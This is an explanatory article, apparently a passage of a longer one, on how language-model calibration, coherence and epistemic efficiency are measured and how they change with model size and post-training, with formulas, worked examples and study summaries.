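# How calibration, Bayesian updating and logical consistency change as language models scale

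## What do calibration, coherence and epistemic efficiency mean for a language model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. People ask these chatbots about medicine, law and next year's elections, where the answer is often uncertain, so it matters how far the probabilities attached to the answers can be trusted. Researchers test calibration by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. They test Bayesian updating by giving the model new evidence and checking whether its probabilities move as far as Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs the revision of beliefs, requires. They test logical consistency by asking linked questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow and whether it will stay dry, and checking whether the answers fit together.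 Because models have grown very quickly, it also matters whether the results of these tests improve with size. At the limit, improvement would lead to what some writers on AI safety call epistemic efficiency, where an onlooker can no longer predict in which direction a model will err.

### Training, scale and reasoning

Developers begin by training a model on a huge body of text with one task, to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. The probability of a whole answer is then a product with one factor for each token, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out:

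$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on are its tokens in order. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards: supervised fine-tuning on sample replies, preference training on judgments about which of two replies is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that pass some check. These later stages favour replies that raters prefer or that pass a check, and the resulting probabilities are not guaranteed to still work as estimates of anything.

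"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute (the total arithmetic used in training). A developer's newer model usually has more of all three and different post-training, so comparing two generations seldom isolates one cause. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this reasoning is separate from scale, because a user or developer can adjust it without changing the parameters. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning length on questions about how confident experts are in statements on climate and health, and found that larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident.

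### Three ways to read a credence

A credence is the probability that a model assigns to a statement, and researchers can't look it up in any single place in the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts existing methods of estimating confidence into three groups.

- Token probability: the researcher reads the probabilities that the model puts on the tokens of an answer, for instance on the letter B in a multiple-choice test. Many commercial services hide these numbers.
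- Stated confidence: the prompt asks for an answer and the chance that it is correct, and the model writes "80%".
- Frequency over repeated samples: the researcher asks the same question many times and counts. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), a commonest answer that turns up in 6 of 10 samples has a score of 0.6.

When a model gives a one-token answer without reasoning, the token's probability matches how often the model gives that answer, apart from sampling error, provided that samples are drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities. The two measures can differ for longer answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same fixed amount of probability. Each wording can therefore have a low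 probability even when the model assigns a high probability to the claim they share. A researcher who counts samples can group these wordings together, whereas the probability of a single string covers only one of them.

Reasoning separates the readouts further. If $z$ stands for a chain of reasoning steps, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains that the model might write, as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets out:

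$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Suppose a model answers the same question many times, and six in ten of its chains of reasoning end at the answer 12 and four in ten at 15. After any one chain, the token probability of that chain's answer may be close to 1, even though the frequency of the answer 12 is only 0.6. What a model's stated confidence should match also depends on when the model gives it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that confidence stated before reasoning should match the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and confidence stated afterwards should match the chance that this particular answer is right. A model could estimate one of these well and the other poorly.

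The token probability of a fixed answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer and its stated confidence constant and changed only the prompt used to measure the answer's token probability. The average probability rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Any claim that one is better calibrated than the other should therefore specify the prompt.

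Stated confidence also tends to be too high. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that models consistently overstated their confidence on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the researchers instead asked each question 100 times, the frequency of the most common answer from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, roughly matched its accuracy. That model is long out of date, but different measures of confidence still disagree in newer work. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same questions. The models tested answered only 16–29% of the ten-option questions correctly, so the size of the gap may differ in stronger models.

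Researchers disagree about what a model's stated confidence measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts: the number is a readout of the token probabilities, or it comes from a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer and rate their confidence, and later had them choose whether to show the answer to a user or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, in four models without reasoning and in four with it. Token probabilities, which Kumaran could compare in the models without reasoning, did not reliably predict the choice better than they predicted correctness. This counts against the readout account and suggests that "80%" in a chatbot's reply may be closer to "I would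 stand by this" than to how often such answers are right.

### Calibration, expected calibration error and the Brier score

Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, by whichever readout, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

A language model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer.

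The expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a number. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect, but the result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end. A worse problem, noted by Finlay and colleagues, is that a model can score close to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, which doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

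The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. The score is "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability rather than exaggerating or hedging.

Take 100 answers, all with confidence 80%, of which 70 are right. There is one bin, and its gap is $|0.70 - 0.80| = 0.10$, which is the ECE. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each wrong one $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$, so the average is $0.7 \times 0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.64 = 0.22$. This total has two parts. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the general formula for predictions that take the values $q_1, \dots, q_K$, where $n_k$ predictions have the value $q_k$ and a share $\bar{y}_k$ of those come true:

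$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\, \bar{y}_k (1 - \bar{y}_k)}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}.$$

In the example, the miscalibration is $(0.8 - 0.7)^2 = 0.01$ and the remaining uncertainty is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Replacing every "80%" with "70%" removes the 0.01 of miscalibration but leaves the 0.21 unchanged.

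To lower the 0.21, the model has to separate the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. If it could divide the same 100 answers into 50 that are right 90% of the time and 50 that are right half the time, and gave them confidences of 90% and 50%, it would still be calibrated, with the same 70 right answers, and its Brier score would fall to 0.17. Some uncertainty may remain however well the model sorts its answers. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) therefore splits the second part again, into information that was in the model's input but that its score does not reflect, and uncertainty that the input could not have resolved. Recalibrating the scores afterwards does not reduce either of these.

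### Coherence

A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. For example, the credences in a statement and its negation must sum to one, and "rain and wind" can't be more probable than "rain". Someone who violates the axioms is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at their own prices that loses them money whatever happens. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth one euro if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost 1.20 euros and pay back one euro, so the forecaster loses 20 cents either way. Researchers base measures of incoherence in language models on such bets, and can compute them without knowing the actual outcomes.

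For the same reason, coherence doesn't guarantee truth. Someone who gave Brazil a 100% chance of winning the 2022 World Cup and every other team zero had perfectly coherent credences, but Argentina won. Calibration is also distinct from usefulness, which Foster and Hart (2022) illustrate in *Calibeating* with a place where it rains every other day. The table shows three forecasters from their example, an added one who is always certain of rain, and another adapted from Kato (2026), *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*. The scores are averages over two questions, whether it will rain and whether it will stay dry.

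| Forecaster | Credence in rain (wet days, dry days) | Credence in no rain (wet days, dry days) | Coherent | Miscalibration | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has spotted the pattern | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has spotted it, but is timid | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Always states the base rate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
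| Always certain of rain | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Right about rain, 0.5 on "no rain" | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | no | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The timid forecaster is miscalibrated but far more useful than the calibrated one who gives the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, every day. The forecaster in the last row is calibrated but incoherent every day, with credences that sum to 1.5 on wet days and 0.5 on dry ones. Kato reports a similar combination in the documentation of TypeSafe AI, which sells a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The documentation calls the model calibrated but also shows it giving a question and its negation probabilities that sum to 1.19. Kato observes that this example need not contradict the claim of calibration.

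Calibration and coherence are not fully independent, however. The sums in the last row average exactly 1, and Kato proves that they must. If the credences on every question are calibrated, their averages equal the true frequencies, and true frequencies are coherent. So if credences in rain and in no rain sum to 1.1 on average, they cannot both be calibrated, and we can tell this without checking the weather. Coherent credences, though, may or may not be calibrated.

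Coherence and calibration are also linked within a forecaster's own beliefs. *On Individual Risk* (2014) recounts a theorem that Dawid published in 1982. It says that a forecaster who derives forecasts from a probability distribution must be certain, under that distribution, that the forecasts will be calibrated overall in the long run. If the forecasts turn out not to be calibrated, something has happened that the forecaster had ruled out, and the whole distribution is discredited.

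### Epistemic efficiency

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines an agent as epistemically efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if you cannot predict directional biases in its estimates there. Its estimates can still be wrong. Nobody should expect even a superintelligence to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, or expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the agent could use any reasoning that revealed the error to correct it. The closest existing example is the short-term price of a heavily traded stock. Such prices sometimes fall sharply, but people who believe they can reliably predict 10% moves over a month are mistaken.

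The article gives no formula. One that fits its words is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y - p \mid I\,] = 0,$$

where $p$ is the agent's credence, $y$ is the outcome, and $I$ is everything the observer knows, including $p$. On average, given what this observer knows, the credence is neither too high nor too low. Written like this, the dependence on the observer is plain. If the observer knows nothing except $p$, the condition is simply calibration. An observer who has noticed that it rains every other day knows more, and can announce each evening whether tomorrow's 50% forecast will prove too low or too high. The base-rate forecaster is efficient relative to one of these people and not the other. The domain matters just as much, since a model could be beyond a doctor's power to correct on chess openings and well within it on diagnoses.

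A calibrated forecaster can still be inefficient relative to an observer who sees a pattern the forecaster has missed. Coherence falls further short of efficiency, since many football fans could have told the man who was certain of Brazil which way he was wrong. Still, efficiency requires both when the observer is moderately attentive. Foster and Hart prove that an observer with no expertise can improve on any uncalibrated forecaster as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the past frequency of the event when the forecaster gave that same forecast. Over a long enough run, this lowers the Brier score by the full amount of the miscalibration. Incoherence is even easier to exploit. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, the probabilities sum to 1.2, which is 0.2 too high whatever the weather, although logic alone is not enough to tell which probability is wrong.

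Commenters on the Arbital article disagree about whether the concept of efficiency is useful. One objects that efficiency relative to X amounts to "smarter in every way than X", and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind at that threshold. The respondent concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defends it as a compact answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will hold a belief they can see is wrong. Another commenter offers a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient, because it would correct any bias it knew of and is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. The proof depends almost entirely on the second premise, which is an assumption about superintelligence that measurements of current models cannot establish.

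The objection about thresholds matters less when studying existing models, because inefficiency comes in degrees. We can choose an observer, such as a statistician with the model's past record or a panel of human forecasters, and measure how much that observer's corrections lower the model's Brier score on new questions. A large improvement shows that the model is not efficient relative to that observer. If there is no improvement, the model may be efficient in this domain, or the observer may have missed a useful correction.

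## Are base models calibrated, and does calibration improve with size?

Base models are close to calibrated when they predict the next token of ordinary text, largely because of how developers train them. An observer who knew only the model's probabilities could improve on them very little, since such improvement is possible only where a model is miscalibrated. For questions and long texts, both calibration and the effect of size on it depend on what the model has to produce and how researchers read out its credences.

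### Why next-token training favours calibration

Pretraining lowers the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper score, so a model gets the lowest expected loss by giving the true probabilities. Suppose a model gives 70% to its favourite next token in many contexts, and that token follows in only 60% of them. On the question of whether the favourite follows, its average loss is

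$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

With a probability of 60%, the loss would be about 0.673. The model could achieve this lower loss with the rule "replace 70% with 60%", without learning anything new about language. A network with billions of parameters can easily represent such a rule, and training pushes it towards whatever lowers the loss. If no remapping of this kind can lower a model's loss, the model is already calibrated.

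Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from single tokens to whole answers. They group different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They then prove that a model is calibrated about its most likely group exactly when no rule of the form "if this group has 70% probability, lower the probability of every wording in it" would reduce the loss. To conclude that real models meet this condition, they assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, an assumption with only partial theoretical support.

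The relevant loss is the loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers, which also train on log loss, are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of language models monitor the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy, and often keep training while the loss on new images rises.

The argument weakens when an answer is long, because the model has to make the correction one token at a time. Suppose a model answers "Paris" too often, in all its wordings, and the remedy is to multiply the weight of every such answer by a factor $c$ below 1. The probability of each next token then becomes

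$$p_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \times \bigl[1 + (c-1)\, g_i\bigr],$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens written so far and $g_i$ is the chance that the answer will end up meaning Paris, given everything up to and including token $i$. The model needs a good estimate of $g_i$ from the first word onwards. That's easy when the question is about a capital city. When the answer is the last line of a page of algebra, the model usually can't tell where it will end up until it has done the algebra. The argument therefore covers only answers whose distribution the model can predict before it starts to write.

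It also covers only text that resembles the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Next-token predictions

The most direct check is to test whether remapping a model's probabilities improves its predictions. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this for 45 public base models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters. They fitted corrections on half of a set of recent web texts, scored them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Correcting the probability of the top token lowered the log loss by at most 0.044%, and slightly raised it in one model. More flexible corrections, which could adjust the whole distribution over tokens, lowered it by less than 0.34%. A better correction might lower the loss further, so these figures are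 a lower limit on the miscalibration. For the 23 models in the Pythia and Qwen families, they also computed the expected calibration error (ECE) of the top token, which ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

The error is already so small that size can't make much difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, the ECE fell by 0.69 percentage points from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and showed no clear change from 14 to 72 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it fell by 0.25 points from 0.6 to 14 billion, which could be chance. The Pythia results are mixed. One of the flexible corrections gained about 2.0 thousandths of a bit per byte of text on the smallest Pythia and 0.6 on the largest, so calibration over the whole distribution seems to have improved with size. But the correction to the top token alone gained 0.3 thousandths of a bit on the largest Pythia, which is small but more than it gained on any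 of the other 44 models.

Over the same range of sizes, the log loss of the Pythia models fell from roughly 1.28 to 0.70 bits per byte, to judge from the percentages that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report. Better calibration can account for only a sliver of that. Their decomposition of the log loss, which parallels the one for the Brier score, shows where the rest comes from:

$$\text{log loss} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q)}_{\text{missed information}} + \text{miscalibration}.$$

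Here $X$ is the context, $Y$ is the next token, and $q$ is the model's prediction. Larger models mostly reduce the second term, which is the information in the context that the prediction leaves out.

An observer with a second model can recover some of that missed information. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the predictions of similar models by averaging their log probabilities, and measured how far the loss fell below that of a typical single model. Their fitted trends for the public models imply that a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks this gain by 24–37% and the avoidable error that remains after averaging by 42–53%. The second range depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss. If the trends hold, averaging removes less error as models grow, but a larger share of the avoidable error. Even if a base model needs almost no recalibration, an observer may therefore still be able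 to improve its predictions by averaging them with those of a similar model.

### Multiple-choice questions

Most of the evidence that calibration improves with size comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were trained on 850 billion tokens, so training compute increased with parameter count but the amount of data did not. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, from the exam questions in MMLU, and from three smaller sets. The prompt labeled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. Each option was therefore a single token, which prevented different wordings of the same answer from splitting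 its probability.

Calibration improved with the number of parameters in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems they found hard, and on TruthfulQA, where Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration. The format may explain the TruthfulQA result, since the prompt showed both the true answer and the misconception before the model chose. Accuracy also rose with size, but across the BIG Bench tasks the researchers saw no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

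Calibration depended heavily on the format of the options. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where options usually span several tokens, and much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the model with 52 billion parameters chose that option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't fix the problem. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the model only has to weigh the options against each other in an ordinary multiple-choice question, whereas "none of the above" requires it to judge each option on its own. The same model could make such judgments in another format. When it had to say whether a single proposed answer was true or false, it was well calibrated except near 0 and 100%, where it was overconfident.

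The models were worse at judging proposed answers they had produced themselves. Without examples in the prompt, the probability they assigned to "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped on questions with short answers. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are hard to judge because they tend to lie near the boundary of what the model rates as plausible.

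Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, could separate the influences more cleanly. The Pythia models they used range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers set three tasks:

- predicting a token at a random position in ordinary text;
- predicting the first token of a name in a passage from Wikipedia, which tests factual memory;
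- answering MMLU questions with lettered options, after five solved examples.

On ordinary text, every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 10 percentage points, and size made only a small difference. On the factual task, accuracy and calibration improved more clearly with size.

On MMLU, none of the Pythia models did much better than guessing, but their ECE fell steadily as they grew. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits. A more modest explanation is that they only spread their probability more evenly across the four options. A model with no useful knowledge is calibrated if it gives each letter about 25%. If it puts 40% on one letter and is right a quarter of the time, it has an error of 15 points. The larger models' confidence did shrink into a lower and narrower range, which fits both explanations.

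Zhu and colleagues also tracked a 1.4-billion-parameter model through training. On ordinary text, the ECE dropped very early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be calibrated long before it has finished learning. Calibration on the factual task took more training, because in the first thousand steps the model got almost nothing right at any level of confidence. On MMLU, calibration improved through most of the training while accuracy barely moved, but the ECE rose at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suspect overfitting but had no later checkpoints to test this. Among other model families, the size trend held in Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5 (which is not a base model), but the original LLaMA models had outliers.

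### Calibration over meanings

People usually ask models open questions rather than multiple-choice ones. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of open questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics, trivia, and the difficult factual questions of SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples. They drew 50 answers to each question from the model's unaltered probabilities and grouped them by meaning. They used another language model to check whether two factual answers agreed, while for mathematics comparing the final number or expression was usually enough.

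The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the answer counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. The researchers then measured calibration error with a variant of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

When base models answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest. Developers seldom publish full training details, so the researchers used accuracy as a proxy for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. They note that this contrasts with the earlier multiple-choice results. Many of the post-trained models in the same experiments were overconfident.

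Base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. They became underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but had only a modest lead over the others. In an extreme case, 60% of the chains of reasoning on every question would reach the right answer and the rest would go wrong in different ways. The most common answer would then always be right, but the model's confidence in it would be only 60%. That is too low for a user who takes a majority vote, but it is accurate for a user who samples once, because 60% of single attempts succeed. Finlay and colleagues proposed this single-attempt success rate as the target for confidence before reasoning.

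The theory implies only that calibration may fail here, since the model can't predict its final answer in advance, and doesn't specify in which direction. To test whether calibration depends on this ability, Nakkiran and colleagues took five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on for each to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The test needs no correct answers, because the add-on only has to match the model's own answers. Where it did this well, the model was well calibrated. The poor cases were the runs with written reasoning and those where the smallest model had to answer in full sentences. The last case is a hint that size can matter when a model is too small to predict its own answer.

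### Long texts

A related calibration error grows as a base model generates longer text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's average entropy, which measures its uncertainty about each next token as it continues its own text, with its average log loss on text that people wrote. The two are equal in a calibrated model, because the model is as uncertain as its errors warrant. They tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. In each family, entropy started near the log loss and rose above it as the text grew longer.

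During training the model always continues human text, whereas in use it continues its own, slips included. Cao and colleagues study a toy version in which a model derails whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th commonest token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then after $m$ training tokens the chance of derailing at each step is proportional to

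$$m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For ordinary prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because new rare words keep appearing. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33.

The measured exponents were about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. At those rates, increasing the number of parameters a hundredfold reduces this error by about a fifth on prose and three quarters on code. The match with theory is encouraging but loose, because the formula relates error to training data, while the measurements relate it to parameters and cover only three datasets.

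In principle, a correction could remove the excess entropy without raising the log loss. The known exact version requires a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that an approximation that needs less computation would work, given good predictions of how uncertain the model will be later in the text, but even that is impractical to run. The difficulty of these corrections fits the account by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn and leaves the others. The underconfidence of base models that reason in writing may have the same cause, since they also spread their probability too widely over many steps, but neither paper tests the connection.

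### When the size trend appears

| Study | Task | Credence or measure | Parameters | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Next token of recent web text | Token probability | 0.5–72 billion (Qwen2.5) | Error falls 0.7 points by 14 billion, then no clear change |
| Zhu and colleagues | Next token of ordinary text | Token probability | 70 million–12 billion | Mild improvement |
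| Zhu and colleagues | First token of a name | Token probability | 70 million–12 billion | Clearer improvement |
| Zhu and colleagues | Lettered exam questions | Token probability | 70 million–12 billion | Steady improvement, with accuracy near chance |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Lettered questions of many kinds | Token probability | 800 million–52 billion | Improvement in almost all cases |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Open questions, answered at once | Frequency over 50 samples | 0.5–72 billion | No visible trend |
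| Cao and colleagues | Long continuations | Entropy against log loss | 410 million–72 billion | Slight on prose, moderate on code |

The trend is strongest where the format is least like running text. To answer a lettered question, a model has to predict that a letter comes next and match each letter to the option beside it. A small model may do this badly and default to one letter, and pretraining will do little to correct this if such prompts are rare in the training text. Extra parameters and solved examples could both help with the format, and Kadavath and colleagues found that both improved calibration. Difficulty with the format would also explain why the trend disappears for open questions with five examples in the prompt, where the model only has to continue a familiar pattern. This is the most plausible way to reconcile the results, though not the only one.

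Part of the disagreement may come from the sensitivity of the measurements. A share estimated from 50 samples has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points on any one question, and Nakkiran and colleagues plotted many families together, against accuracy instead of parameters. An improvement of less than one point within a single family, like the one in Qwen2.5, could go unnoticed in such a plot. The models also differ in age. The Pythia and Anthropic models are older, and a small model from 2024 may already be as well calibrated as a much larger one from 2022. Testing lettered questions and sampled answers on the same checkpoints of one family, with and without solved examples, would separate the effect of format from that of model age.

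## What does post-training do to calibration?

Post-training usually makes a model more accurate but overconfident. Base models are calibrated because they are trained with log loss, which penalizes exaggerated probabilities. Much of post-training rewards good replies instead, and a model maximizes that reward by giving its best guess every time, however unsure it is. How much calibration is lost depends on the training method, and a simple correction sometimes restores most of it.

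### Calibration before and after

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which plotted calibration curves for the base and post-trained models. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount, post-training made calibration worse. Few developers have repeated the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

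Newer evidence therefore comes from open models, whose developers publish both the base and post-trained versions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pairs on MMLU exam questions, using the token probabilities of the answer letters. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the post-trained model's own chat format, where special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

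| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Wrong answers in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 25.5% |

On average, post-training raised calibration error by 13.1 points with the plain prompt, and the chat format added another 2.7. Post-training also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the chat format raised it by another 1.1. Most of the added miscalibration therefore comes from the change in the weights.

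In each family, the larger post-trained model has a much lower calibration error than the smaller one, but most of the difference comes from the larger model's higher accuracy. A model that is always certain of its answer has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. Dividing the error by the share of wrong answers removes this effect. The ratio falls only from 0.54 to 0.53 in Llama 3.1, from 0.89 to 0.82 in Qwen3 and from 1.01 to 0.96 in Gemma 3, where both models are about as overconfident as they can be at their level of accuracy.

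Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same pattern on open questions. Among the overconfident models, calibration error had little relation to accuracy apart from this ceiling. They also found that post-trained models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on school mathematics, like the base models, but still overconfident on harder mathematics.

### How rewards sharpen probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes replies, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so that the text stays fluent. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the new probabilities $\pi(y)$ should maximise

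$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The best solution multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

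$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a calibrated model faces many questions on which it gives 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B. A is right on 60% of them. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model can't tell the questions apart, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds change from 1.5 to

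$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} = 1.5 \times e^{2} \approx 11.1,$$

which is a split of about 92 to 8. The model has learned nothing new about the questions, and A is still right 60% of the time, so it is now overconfident by 32 points. A weaker penalty sharpens the split further, to about 99 to 1 at $\beta = 0.05$, while a penalty of $\beta = 1$ gives only 65 to 35.

When the true probabilities of two answers are 60/40, a model that samples them at 60/40 is right 52% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$). Sampling at 92/8 earns more reward because the model is right 58% of the time, but its log loss worsens from 0.67 to 1.06. Pretraining would have pushed the model back to 60/40, but the reward depends only on which answer the model gives, so it provides no incentive to keep the alternatives at their true probabilities.

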